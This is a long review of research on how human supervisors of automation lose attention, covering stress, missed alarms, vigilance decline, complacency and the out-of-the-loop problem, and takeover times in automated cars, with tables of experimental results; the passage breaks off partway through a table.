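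Narrowed attention harms performance when something important happens outside its range, which is a particular risk for someone supervising several machines. *A Touchpad-Based Method for Inducing Attentional Tunneling* (Begault, Christopher and colleagues, 2016) quotes Wickens's definition of tunnelling as attending to one source of information, one explanation or one goal for longer than is optimal, given the expected harm from neglecting the others. By this definition, spending twenty seconds on one drone's faulty motor may be sensible if the other five drones are flying over empty fields, but far too long if one of them is approaching a building.

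A person may also narrow their attention on purpose. Yates and colleagues distinguish a strategic response, such as deciding to check only the most important information because time is short, from a reactive one that the person can't control. An operator's eye movements could look the same in both cases. But explaining the risk of neglecting the other drones would help only an operator who was choosing where to look, while one who was reacting involuntarily would need enough practice to make a wider scan automatic.

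Attention may narrow even without stress. Laney, Heuer and Reisberg argued in 2003 that laboratory studies of emotional memory rely on gruesome pictures, which may hold attention because they are striking rather than because they arouse people. Likewise, an operator may fixate on a flashing red icon because it flashes, not because of stress.

### Working memory under stress

Stress can also affect working memory, which a supervisor needs to compare readings or remember which drone is waiting for an answer. In 1993, Giesbrecht and colleagues tested people after immersing them in cold water. The participants could still repeat a series of digits in the order they heard them, but did worse at repeating them backwards, which requires holding and rearranging them. This suggests that stress harms tasks that require people to work on information more than tasks that only require repeating it.

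The psychologist Michael Eysenck has suggested that worry occupies working memory, so an operator who is imagining a crash has less left for comparing a motor reading with the wind speed. Giesbrecht's result doesn't test this explanation, because cold can also impair thinking through its effects on the body.

Stressful settings do not always impair performance. When Slaven and Windle simulated a cold, disabled submarine in 1999, they found no significant decline in working memory or other measures of performance, although participants felt they had done worse. The researchers thought motivation and the presence of shipmates might have helped.

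### Adaptation and effort

Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A dynamic model of stress and sustained attention*, treat the task itself as a main source of stress. In their model, people adapt to a wide range of demands, so performance stays level across the middle of the range instead of rising to a narrow peak as in the inverted U. As demand moves towards either extreme, with far too much or far too little to do, people first become uncomfortable, then perform worse, and finally may fail physically, for example by losing consciousness. Hancock and Warm also argue that the change at each boundary could be abrupt.

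For someone supervising drones, the model predicts that adding a fourth or fifth drone may barely affect performance, but adding one more could make it collapse suddenly. It also predicts that the operator will feel the strain before performance drops.

Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, tested the model on 318 students. Two-digit numbers appeared on a screen, and students pressed a key when the digits were the same or differed by one, as in 54. Each student watched one, two, four and eight displays in turn, at one of four speeds. The table shows the share of target numbers they detected.

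| Displays | 8 events a minute | 12 events | 16 events | 20 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 93% | 90% | 88% |
| 2 | 89% | 88% | 86% | 76% |
| 4 | 87% | 75% | 74% | 63% |
| 8 | 55% | 51% | 49% | 28% |

With eight displays, detection changed little over the three slower speeds and then dropped sharply at the fastest, as the model predicts. But with fewer displays the decline was mostly more gradual, and discomfort did not reliably come before worse performance. Between the two fastest speeds with eight displays, detection fell from 49% to 28%, while average workload rose only from 52 to 56 on a 100-point scale. A supervisor's own sense of strain might therefore give little warning of a sharp drop in performance.

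The collapse may have had more to do with time than with stress. Each number stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, which a pilot study had shown to be the minimum for scanning all eight displays. At 20 events a minute, a new event began every three seconds on average, so students had about half a second to spare. Targets also made up a smaller share of the numbers at the faster speeds, which can by itself make people miss more of them. The experiment did not test the effect of too little demand, and Szalma and Teo note a lack of direct evidence that it causes the predicted failure in complex mental tasks.

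In Robert Hockey's theory, people have more control over how demand affects their performance. They compare their performance with their goals and decide how much effort to put in. When demand rises, they can try harder and maintain their performance, but with more distress and fatigue, or they can lower their goals, which reduces both effort and distress. Performance therefore declines gradually, and the main task usually declines last because people give it priority over less important ones.

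If Hockey is right, an operator under stress may land the faulty drone perfectly while checking the other five less often, and may be tired when the next fault occurs. A company that looked only at the landing would find nothing wrong. The psychologist Anthony Gaillard similarly concluded that people can maintain performance by trying harder, but only for short periods before the physical and mental strain becomes high.

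Szalma and Teo found that students' comfort declined gradually rather than suddenly, which supports Hockey on one point. However, one can use his theory to explain almost any level of performance after the fact by claiming that people tried harder or gave up. A proper test has to measure effort and performance on the less important tasks as well as the main one.

### Alarms that people don't hear

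Sound alerts can reduce how much a supervisor has to watch, but a busy person may fail to hear them, which psychologists call inattentional deafness. In *Failure to Detect Critical Auditory Alerts in the Cockpit*, Dehais and colleagues (2014) had 28 private and other non-airline pilots make two landings in a simulator. An alarm sounded during both, and one also involved windshear, a dangerous sudden change in the wind. All 28 pilots noticed the alarm in the landing without windshear, but 11 (39%) failed to report it or respond appropriately in the landing with windshear.

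With so few pilots, the true rate of missed alarms in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from about 24% to 58%. Pilots who had already encountered the alarm seemed less likely to miss it. Of the 11 who missed it, three had made the landing without windshear first, while the other eight first encountered the alarm during the windshear. If half the pilots started with each landing, the miss rates were 3 in 14 and 8 in 14, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

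The windshear made the pilots busier and may also have frightened them, so the experiment can't show whether workload or fear made them miss the alarm. People can miss sounds without being afraid. The Conversation's *Why pilots don't always hear alarms* describes listeners who failed to notice an electric guitar solo in the middle of a piece by Richard Strauss.

Nilli Lavie's load theory offers an explanation that doesn't involve stress. When a task uses most of a person's perceptual capacity, little is left for anything else, including sounds. As Begault and colleagues recount, Macdonald and Lavie found in 2011 that people missed an unexpected sound more often during a demanding visual search than during an easy one. In 2015, Raveh and Lavie found much the same even when people expected the sound. Seeing and hearing must therefore share some capacity, which limits how much a designer can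 gain by replacing a visual alert with a sound.

In load theory, a heavy load on working memory has the opposite effect and makes irrelevant events more distracting. An operator searching a crowded video picture may therefore miss an alarm, while one trying to remember a list of call signs may find the alarm hard to ignore. *Inattentional deafness to auditory alarms*, which describes an experiment with 13 pilots in a moving simulator, also raises the possibility that the brain gives vision priority over hearing through direct connections between the two.

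Choosing operators with good working memory may not prevent them from missing unexpected events. In *Does working memory capacity predict cross modally induced failures of awareness* (Kreitz, 2015), neither working memory capacity nor skill at the main task predicted who would notice an unexpected sound or object.

By contrast, the student pilots in Wickens's drone experiment who had alarms noticed 98% of failures, even when flying two drones. They heard alarms repeatedly during their missions, whereas the pilots in Dehais's simulator had to notice a single alarm during an emergency. High detection rates in a test with frequent alarms may therefore be a poor guide to how operators will respond to a rare one.

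### Experienced people and social pressure

Stress can affect novices more than experienced people. Alan Baddeley found that danger narrowed divers' attention but affected experienced divers less, which he attributed to their being less anxious. In flight simulator experiments by Alan Stokes and colleagues, stress worsened novice pilots' decisions but had little effect on experts' decisions.

In the 1980s, Gary Klein and his colleagues interviewed experienced fire commanders about difficult incidents and found that they had seldom compared several options. The commanders recognised what kind of fire they were facing, thought of a suitable action, imagined how it would turn out and went ahead unless they foresaw a problem. This takes less time and working memory than weighing alternatives, which suggests that stress would disrupt it less.

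Klein relied on commanders' memories of their own thinking and did not control their stress levels. Recognition also depends on having seen similar situations before. A fire commander attends many fires, but someone supervising reliable drones may rarely see a motor fail and may never have seen anything like a new software fault. Familiar methods can also be a handicap. Lehner and colleagues found in 1997 that teams under time pressure went back to methods they knew well, although they had recently learned better ones.

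Other evidence suggests that moderate pressure may have no measurable effect on how people divide their attention. In *Pressure in the spotlight*, Pennanen and Oksama (2026) asked 30 students to manage four moving pointers, resetting each with a mouse click just as it reached a target. Some pointers reached their targets more often than others, so they needed more attention. The researchers registered their predictions and main analyses before collecting data, so they could not choose whichever analysis gave the most interesting result.

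Every student did the task under three conditions. In one, they worked alone without added pressure. In another, an experimenter sat behind them and filmed them (monitoring pressure). In the third, the researchers falsely told them that they and a partner would each earn a €10 voucher only if they improved their score by about 20% (outcome pressure). Pennanen and Oksama expected outcome pressure to lower scores and draw students' eyes towards the less important pointers.

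Neither happened. Scores averaged 126.1 without pressure, 123.5 with monitoring and 128.4 with the voucher at stake. These differences were well within what chance would produce. In all three conditions, students spent about 40% of their time looking at the most important pointer.

The pressure may have been too weak to test the theories properly. Students' pupils were wider under pressure, but pupils also widen with effort, and the students' anxiety ratings did not rise significantly. The sample was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could easily have missed a small one. A sound also played every second after a student missed a target, which may have prevented attentional narrowing. Since the task was fast in all three conditions, the study can't show the effect of time pressure. Endres and colleagues reported in 2020 that time pressure made people worse at holding back a response,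 but being monitored did not.

Pennanen and Oksama then looked only at the 15 students whose pupils had widened most. In this group, scores fell from 135.8 without pressure to 108.8 with monitoring, and the students clicked too early more often, but their eye movements still didn't change. Being watched may therefore have disrupted their hand movements rather than their attention. But the researchers chose this group after seeing the data, and they treat the result as an idea for further research.

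### Laboratory stress and real danger

Ethical rules limit how far researchers can frighten people, and participants usually know roughly what will happen to them. Yates and colleagues point out that experiments therefore lack serious threat and surprise, two of the things that make emergencies stressful. Researchers generally have to assume that severe stress has the same kind of effect as mild stress, only stronger, and Yates and colleagues think it is impossible to say whether this is true. A parent choosing a treatment for a seriously ill child may think in an entirely different way from someone who might lose a 50-cent bonus and can treat a decision as a puzzle.

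The evidence that attention narrows comes mostly from laboratories. Staal lists 17 publications that support this. Ten are laboratory studies, three are reviews and three used simulations. He classes only one as real-world research, a 2001 article by Ozel on escaping from fires, and he describes its conclusions as theory drawn from earlier research.

People react more strongly to real danger than to simulated danger. In 1989 Wilson, Skelly and Purvis found that pilots' heart rates were 50% higher in real flight emergencies than in simulated ones. Mears and Cleary reported in 1980 that divers in deep water were more anxious and less skilful with their hands than those in shallow water or a pressure chamber. These studies show that simulations produce less stress, but they don't show how much more an operator would miss in a real emergency, because neither heart rate nor manual skill measures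 attention directly.

Fighter pilots are a clearer example of attention failing outside the laboratory. After training, 99% of them can withstand nine times the force of gravity for about 15 seconds by tensing their muscles, but some lose consciousness at lower forces in operational flying. McCarthy (1996) attributed this to flying and fighting, which leave pilots less attention for tensing their muscles. Similarly, a drone operator who handles a motor failure well in a separate exercise might do worse while managing five other drones.

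Accident investigations study people who were in real danger, but investigators have to infer what those people were attending to. Robert Helmreich concluded that time pressure and other stresses had probably contributed to the pilots' decision to take off with ice on the wings before the 1989 Air Ontario crash at Dryden. He already knew the research on stress. Yates and colleagues note that such knowledge helps investigators look for the effects of stress but may also lead them to see effects that aren't there.

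## Why does attention fail when little is happening?

Emergencies are rare, and most supervisory work is quiet. An operator with a low workload and no deadline may watch six drones for hours without a fault. People who watch for rare events tend to miss more of them as time passes, and the decline often begins within half an hour. The operator may therefore miss a motor failure despite having plenty of time to look around.

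### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, British airmen searched radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay. Although they were well trained and motivated, they missed more submarines the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. In his clock test, a pointer moved round a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump, which the observer had to report. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session, according to the National Academies' review *Vigilance and Target Detection*.

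Psychologists call this fall in detection the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, detection stopped falling after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the drop came in the first 15. If the same happens at work, an operator on a four-hour shift spends most of it at the lower level of detection.

False alarms often fall along with hits, which suggests that people's response bias changes and they become more reluctant to report anything. This may be reasonable, since people often begin a watch expecting more signals than they get. Sensitivity falls mainly in demanding tasks, where signals are faint, events come quickly or the observer has to compare each event with a standard held in memory. An operator who has to remember a motor's normal current is therefore more likely to lose sensitivity than one whose display marks the normal range.

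A watch with few faults can still contain many events to inspect. People detect fewer signals when harmless events follow one another faster, and their performance tends to decline more steeply during the watch, even when the proportion of real signals stays the same. For a drone operator, the number of routine readings to check may matter as much as the number of failures.

Keeping watch is not restful, even when little happens. In a 1971 experiment by Marianne Frankenhaeuser and colleagues, three hours of watching for brighter lights raised people's levels of adrenaline and noradrenaline, as did three hours of a busy task with buttons, levers and pedals. In another experiment, ratings of fatigue rose by 120% over 40 minutes. Estimates of the workload vary. The National Academies review describes several experiments with scores near the top of the NASA-TLX workload scale, but *Effects of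 sensory modality and task duration on performance, workload, and stress* (2004) reports middling scores for a 40-minute watch, during which frustration rose steadily.

### Three explanations

Resource theorists think continuous watching uses up attention faster than people can replenish it. On this view, the operator is overloaded even though little seems to be happening. Other psychologists blame underload, which means having too little to do. They think a bored operator still has enough attention but directs it to other thoughts, such as plans for the evening.

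In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton propose that attentional capacity itself shrinks when workload falls, a theory they call malleable attentional resources. Suppose handling a motor failure takes 70 units of attention. An operator with the usual 100 units can cope, but one whose capacity has shrunk to 50 during a quiet hour is overloaded. Unlike the daydreamer, this operator would struggle even with their full attention on the drone. The theory's practical importance depends on how quickly capacity recovers. If recovery takes a few seconds, the shrinkage matters only in the most urgent cases.

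| Explanation | What happens during the watch | Likely effect of giving the operator more to do |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted resources | Attention runs down | Faster decline |
| Mind-wandering | Attention goes elsewhere | Slower decline, up to a point |
| Shrinking capacity | Total attention falls to match demand | More capacity when a fault occurs |

The effects of fast events and memory demands favour the depletion explanation. But in the 1960s Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch 6 to 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline in performance, although people missed many signals throughout. Harry Jerison found that when people watched three displays, the decline began with the first signal. Adding work can either prevent the decline or hasten it, and none of the three explanations predicts which will happen.

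Sudden changes in demand are a better test of whether capacity shrinks. In 1975 Judith Krulewitz and colleagues switched people abruptly from slow to fast events, and these people then detected considerably fewer signals than those who had watched fast events throughout. Shrunken capacity would explain this, whereas depletion would predict the opposite, because the people with the easier start should have had more attention left. But Earl Wiener found a similar effect in 1977 when the change came between sessions, so fast events may just seem faster to people used to slow ones.

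Other kinds of change gave different results. In 1990 Jonathan Gluckman moved people from one monitoring task to two, and they did as well as people who had done two throughout. People who moved from two tasks to one did worse at first, as if the busy period had tired them. In a 1992 experiment, the signals became harder or easier to see, and the earlier condition had no lasting effect in either case. Young and Stanton's theory and its main rival each fit only some of these results.

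Wang and colleagues' experiment with a vibrating vest also compared monitoring on the ground and in the air. In the air, hazards could come from 14 positions at three altitudes, against eight positions at one level on the ground. With screens alone, participants rated their workload at 5.44 out of 10 in the air and 4.74 on the ground. They also rated the attention they had available higher in the air, at 5.09 against 4.50. The idea that capacity expands with demand predicts these higher attention ratings, but so does Kahneman's theory, because people try harder at harder tasks.

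Average awareness scores were lower in the air, at 15.98 against 21.28. Part of this gap comes from the scoring, which subtracts the demand of the situation from people's ratings of their attention and understanding. A more demanding situation can therefore lower someone's score even if they know just as much about it. Understanding was also lower in the air, at 4.30 against 4.99. Each trial had only about ten quiet seconds before a sound signaled the hazard, so the experiment can't show how an uneventful hour would affect attention.

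### Supervising a self-driving car

Cars that steer and keep their speed automatically have put many ordinary drivers in the position of Mackworth's observers. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) had participants watch the road for hazards for 40 minutes in a simulated automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected far fewer hazards and took longer to respond to those they did detect. Participants also found the monitoring demanding and distressing.

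The same researchers then tested whether overload or underload was the cause. Sixty drivers travelled through fog at 60 miles an hour, past cars waiting at junctions. About one car in 19 stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane, and drivers had to press a button when they saw one. Each car was visible for about a third of a second. Some drivers passed 15 cars a minute and others 30. The cars alternated between left and right for some drivers and appeared on an unpredictable side for others.

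Drivers detected fewer dangerous cars when the cars came faster or from an unpredictable side. Detection also fell over time, mostly between the first ten minutes and the second ten. Drivers grew more reluctant to press the button, possibly because dangerous cars had been more common during practice. But they also became worse at telling dangerous cars from safe ones, which a change in expectations cannot explain.

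The researchers concluded that drivers were overloaded, but their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence for the decline itself. Almost any theory predicts that people will do worse with twice as many cars to judge. If the drivers' attention was being depleted, their performance should also have fallen faster over time in the harder conditions. Detection dropped by 20% in the hardest condition and 6% in the easiest, but differences of this size could be due to chance. Drivers also rated their workload about the same in all the conditions, so they may not notice when a watch has become too hard for them.

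Judging 15 or 30 cars a minute, with a third of a second for each, is also very different from watching an empty motorway. Cabrall and colleagues (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance tasks and the tasks in published driving experiments, and recommended including more features of real driving. In Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019), Greenlee says that drivers must stay alert until automation is completely reliable, but that the research shows they do not. The simulator results support the claim that drivers do not stay alert, but only for a hard, repetitive watch. They don't measure how fast attention declines when there is almost nothing to inspect.

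Monotony may be a better explanation when little is happening. *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving* argues that passive monitoring can cause attention to decline without the effort of an active task. Sleepiness is another possibility. In the three simulator studies of *Supervision of a self-driving vehicle unmasks latent sleepiness*, 59 people each drove for about 48 minutes and supervised a self-driving car for about as long, with their hands on the wheel. The researchers recorded brain activity and the slow, rolling eye movements that come with falling asleep. Supervising brought out sleepiness that manual driving had masked.

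On this account, a quiet watch reveals existing tiredness more than it causes it, which matters for night shifts. In a 1973 experiment with simulated radar, detection fell from 100% to 70% as people's time without sleep rose from 6 to 66 hours.

Manual driving doesn't eliminate the vigilance decrement, but it seems to reduce it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2024) compared manual and automated driving directly in *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving*.

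### Separating disengagement from lost vigilance

An operator who misses a fault may have been drowsy, or wide awake and thinking about something else. In *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of each state in people's eyes. Twelve volunteers supervised a simulated autopilot for about 90 minutes. From time to time the autopilot clearly changed the aircraft's speed, altitude, heading or flaps, and the volunteer had to judge whether the change was in the same direction as the last one.

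The wait between changes varied from 8 to 92 seconds. Short waits were the most common, in a pattern that kept people from predicting the next change. The researchers assumed that people would disengage during long waits and lose vigilance over the whole session, so they could study the two separately.

People responded more slowly after long waits, by roughly a quarter of a second between the shortest wait and the longest. They had also moved their eyes less beforehand and looked at each place for longer. As the session went on, however, their looks at each place became shorter, and they blinked more often and for longer. Their eyelids also seemed to droop, but this result became uncertain when the researchers allowed for differences between individuals.

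Eye movements differed between the two conditions, but only the long waits came with slower responses. People did not become slower or less accurate over the 90 minutes, perhaps because they had a break halfway. The loss of vigilance is therefore an inference from blinking, and the study can't show that this loss harmed supervision. The researchers also excluded the changes that people didn't respond to, about 10% of the total, though these would be the most serious errors in a cockpit.

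A computer model used the eye movements to predict whether each person's next response would be fast or slow. At best it was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An employer could not rely on it to detect when an operator had stopped paying attention, even if the same patterns appeared in pilots on long flights.

### Complacency

People may also stop watching a machine because they have had little reason to watch it. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its actual reliability warrants. The word appeared in reports of aircraft incidents well before anyone measured the behaviour in an experiment.

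Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested 40 people on a flight simulation with three tasks. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges and corrected most faults. They also had to catch the faults the automation missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability caught far fewer of the missed faults than the others did.

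When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught the faults very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. Boredom alone therefore doesn't explain the result, and something else has to compete for the operator's attention. An operator might check a reliable drone regularly when they have no other work, but leave it to the autopilot when they are also answering messages.

*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment of this kind with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred every ten minutes. At high reliability the automation dealt with 14 of them and left two to the person, and at low reliability it dealt with nine and left seven. A missed fault lasted ten seconds. In the last 20 minutes the automation stopped working altogether. People whose automation had kept the same reliability until then caught more faults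 than before, but still fewer than those who had learned to expect changes.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling such behaviour complacent. A person can divide their attention in the best possible way and still miss a signal because they were looking at something else that also needed watching. The charge of complacency amounts to blaming "the operator for failure to detect signals", as they put it in a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*. Their objection matters outside the laboratory because accident investigators also use the word, as they did after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

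The 1992 experiment illustrates their point. To be sure of seeing every ten-second fault, a person would have to look at the gauges at least every ten seconds, or 60 times in ten minutes. At high reliability, only two faults in that time would need a response. Someone who looked every 20 seconds would catch about half of the faults and have more time for the tracking and fuel tasks. That may be the better strategy if each look makes tracking worse. The researchers also encouraged it by telling participants to concentrate on the manual tasks while still supervising the automation.

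To show complacency, then, researchers have to compare how often a person looks with how often they should look, not just count missed faults. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* takes this approach, assigning penalties to different ways of dividing attention in a simulation of the same kind. In the model, the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to earlier data, the model indicated that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred higher penalties than necessary, at least at first. This supports the charge of complacency, but the result depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

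Moray and Inagaki's argument also leaves part of the 1992 result unexplained. If people had adjusted their checking sensibly to the system's reliability, those who had to deal with seven faults every ten minutes should have checked more than those who had to deal with two. Yet among people with constant reliability, the two groups caught similar proportions of the faults the system missed. The groups were small and could have hidden a real difference. But Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted that constancy would matter, drawing on the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea that people form a view of a device when they first encounter it and stop revising that view if the device keeps behaving the same way.

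### The out-of-the-loop problem

An operator can look at the right screen and still be unready to act. The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have taking over a task that a machine has been doing for them. They may take longer to notice a failure, misjudge its cause or choose the wrong response. Poor vigilance, complacency and fading skills contribute to the problem, as does the loss of feedback that people get from doing a job by hand, such as the pull of a steering wheel.

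In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system (a program that applies rules taken from specialists). The program did anywhere from none to all of the work. When it failed, the people who had relied on it most took longer to decide for themselves, and they had understood the situation less well before the failure. Endsley and Kiris thought this happened mainly because people had stopped actively processing information and were passively receiving it. An operator has to think about the wind to plan a drone's route, but can watch a computer plan it without considering what the wind speed on the screen means.

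Drivers show a similar change. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, most people responded early to developing hazards when they drove themselves, but tended to wait and react when they supervised a car that steered itself. A driver who waits for a hazard to become obvious has less time to take over.

### Does more automation make recovery worse?

If doing the work keeps people ready, the more a machine does, the less ready its supervisor should be. Researchers call a machine's share of the work its degree of automation. Automation can take on four stages of work, which are gathering information, analysing it, recommending a decision and carrying out an action. The degree is higher when the machine does more within a stage or takes on later stages. A console that highlights an unusual motor current has a low degree of automation, while one that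 lands the drone by itself has a high degree.

In a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, Linda Onnasch and colleagues found that higher degrees of automation improved routine performance and tended to reduce workload. But they also reduced people's situation awareness and made them perform worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder. The harm seemed most likely when the automation chose actions rather than only analysing information.

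If this trade-off holds, a company that automates landings might have fewer bad landings on ordinary days but more crashes when the software fails. Which effect is larger depends on how often the software fails. In a hypothetical case where higher automation prevents one crash in every 10,000 flights but causes one extra crash in every 50 software failures, it would reduce crashes overall as long as the software failed on fewer than one flight in 200.

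Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning questioned in 2019 whether the trade-off exists outside simple laboratory tasks. They tested professional operators in a realistic process-control simulation and did not find it. Professional operators know their plant well and have several sources of information about it, so they may not lose track of events under automation as students who have just learned a task do.

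Christopher Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied in 2020 that the experiment was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation and to how the researchers had assessed situation awareness. They also pointed out that the experiment did not measure routine performance and may have included too few operators to detect the effect, and that the operators' own ratings partly supported the trade-off.

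Wickens and Onnasch were defending their own meta-analysis, but their point about numbers is fair, because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. It still does not show that the trade-off holds generally. The trade-off has good support in laboratory tasks, but a search for it among professionals did not find it, so whether it applies to them remains open. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, also accept the general pattern but note exceptions.

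### Air traffic control with imperfect automation

Griffiths and colleagues tested the trade-off on 204 students and asked whether people's own ratings could predict when they would miss a failure. The students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation, usually with about eight aircraft on the screen. They accepted aircraft into their area, handed them over as they left, and had to prevent conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close to each other. After training on manual control, each student worked through three half-hour scenarios with automation.

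Half of the students had a lower degree of automation, which highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths. Some of these pairs would pass each other safely, so the student had to judge each pair and act if necessary. The other half had a higher degree, which prevented conflicts by sending one aircraft up 1,000 feet. In both groups the automation missed the same 6 of 30 conflicts, two in each scenario, and the student had to notice and resolve them.

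Students with higher automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve the conflicts the automation missed. At 510 knots, a speed used in the simulation, an aircraft covers about 1.7 nautical miles in that time, a third of the five-mile separation the students had to maintain. But the two groups did not differ reliably in how many missed conflicts they resolved. Students with lower automation raised more false alarms, and the small differences in workload could have been due to chance. The results therefore support one part of the trade-off, slower recovery, but don't clearly show the rest. The experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it can't show whether a loss of awareness caused the delay.

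Every three minutes the simulation paused, and students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The researchers compared each person's ratings in the minutes before a failure with their average. The table shows how the odds of resolving a missed conflict changed with each one-point rise in a rating.

| Rise of one point above a person's own average | Both groups together | Lower automation | Higher automation |
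|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 1.75 times lower | 2.02 times lower | 1.51 times lower |
| Fatigue | 1.40 times lower | 1.71 times lower | No clear effect |
| Trust | 1.36 times higher | 1.54 times higher | No clear effect |
| Engagement | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |

For someone who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts, a one-point rise in workload would lower the figure to about 70% and a one-point rise in fatigue to about 74%, while a one-point rise in trust would raise it to about 84%. Students who were more tired than the others also resolved fewer conflicts. The differences between the two columns on the right may be chance, because a statistical model that let the effects vary with the degree of automation predicted performance no better than one that did not.

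The effect of workload fits poorly with the theory that underload leaves supervisors unready. Even with higher automation, students missed more conflicts when they felt busier than usual, not when they had less to do. However, they were accepting and handing over aircraft throughout, and a failure occurred roughly every 15 minutes, so their job was never as quiet as a long watch over reliable drones. Heavy traffic might also have both raised their workload ratings and made the next conflict harder to spot.

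The result on trust seems to contradict complacency, in which people who trust a system check it less. It also differs from the same group's earlier experiment with higher automation, where a one-point rise in trust slowed responses by 9.79 seconds among people who already trusted the system more than most. But that result concerned speed, while the new one concerns accuracy and comes mainly from students with lower automation. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that these students' trust rose as they learned which pairs the system would highlight. Such trust could help them notice when the system failed to highlight a pair it should have.

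The analysis of both groups together tested 24 relationships between ratings and performance. About one would look significant by chance, but four did, all involving accuracy. They probably reflect a real effect, but the details differed between experiments. When the researchers tested another 102 students from the same university with the same higher automation, they could not reproduce their earlier findings on trust and fatigue, and workload now made a difference when it had not before. The two experiments therefore support using different ratings to adapt a system's degree of automation to the operator's condition.

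## How fast can a supervisor take over control?

Griffiths's students had to notice for themselves that the automation had missed a conflict. Other systems give a warning. For example, a car that steers itself may sound a chime when the lane markings ahead disappear, and the driver then has to resume driving. A takeover is the transfer of control from the machine to the person, and the time budget is how long the person has to act after the warning. Most measurements of takeovers come from such cars, whose drivers may read or watch videos until the warning sounds.

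### From the warning to a steady car

A driver who is reading when the car's takeover chime sounds has to notice it, look at the road, understand what is wrong, choose between braking and changing lanes, act, and then steady the car. A drone operator goes through the same steps with a map and a console. The steps overlap, since a driver can reach for the wheel while still looking around.

Drivers usually put their hands on the wheel before they understand the situation. In an experiment that Gold and Bengler reported in 2014, drivers who had five seconds to take over first looked at the road after 0.7 seconds and touched the wheel after 1.5. In a similar experiment with the same time limit, drivers first braked or steered deliberately after 2.1 seconds. Reaching for the wheel doesn't require a decision, because the movement is the same whether the hazard is a crashed car or a missing lane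 marking. To choose a manoeuvre, drivers need to know where the other cars are, and those who are out of the loop have to find that out first.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on takeovers. It defines takeover time as the time from the warning to the driver's first conscious input, which usually means turning the wheel more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%. It excludes hand contact partly because earlier researchers found that drivers took about the same time to touch the wheel in every scenario, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. A car that hands over control as soon as it detects hands on the wheel could therefore do so too early. Even a conscious input doesn't prove that the driver understands the situation, because people sometimes brake to gain time to think.

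Steadying the car can take longer than any other part of a takeover. In the simulator study *Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and Lai, 2014), drivers took 10 to 15 seconds to resume control after the automation switched itself off without advance warning, and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely.

### Five seconds or seven

In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) compared giving drivers five or seven seconds to take over from an automated car. BMW employees rode at 120 km/h in the company's driving simulator while doing a visual task on a tablet. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring unless it requested a takeover. After about 14 minutes, the car in front swerved aside and revealed an accident blocking the lane. At the same moment, a tone sounded, five or seven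 seconds before the car would have hit the accident. The next lane was empty, so drivers could steer around the accident or brake. A second group drove the same route manually, without the tone.

| Average result | 5 seconds | 7 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after automation | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after automation | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Strongest acceleration after automation | 6.81 m/s² | 5.67 m/s² |
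| Strongest acceleration when driving by hand | 2.89 m/s² | 1.78 m/s² |

Drivers given five seconds to take over reacted faster than those given seven, but they braked more and checked their mirrors and blind spot less. Three of the 15 stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Drivers given seven seconds used about 0.8 seconds of the extra two before acting, which left 1.2 seconds more for the manoeuvre. Most drivers in both groups did not look over their shoulder, so they could have hit a car in their blind spot.

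The groups were small, and the difference in acceleration between the two budgets could easily be chance. The contrast with manual driving is clearer. Drivers who had been using the tablet and had seven seconds to respond manoeuvred about twice as hard as manual drivers who had five, so the two extra seconds did not make up for ignoring the road, but only five manual drivers faced the shorter budget. Seven seconds became a common choice in later experiments, although these results don't show that it is enough.

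### What slows a driver down

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, depending on the study and the conditions, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. To find what caused the differences, the researchers compared pairs of conditions within the same study.

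| Change in conditions | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | 1.35 s slower |
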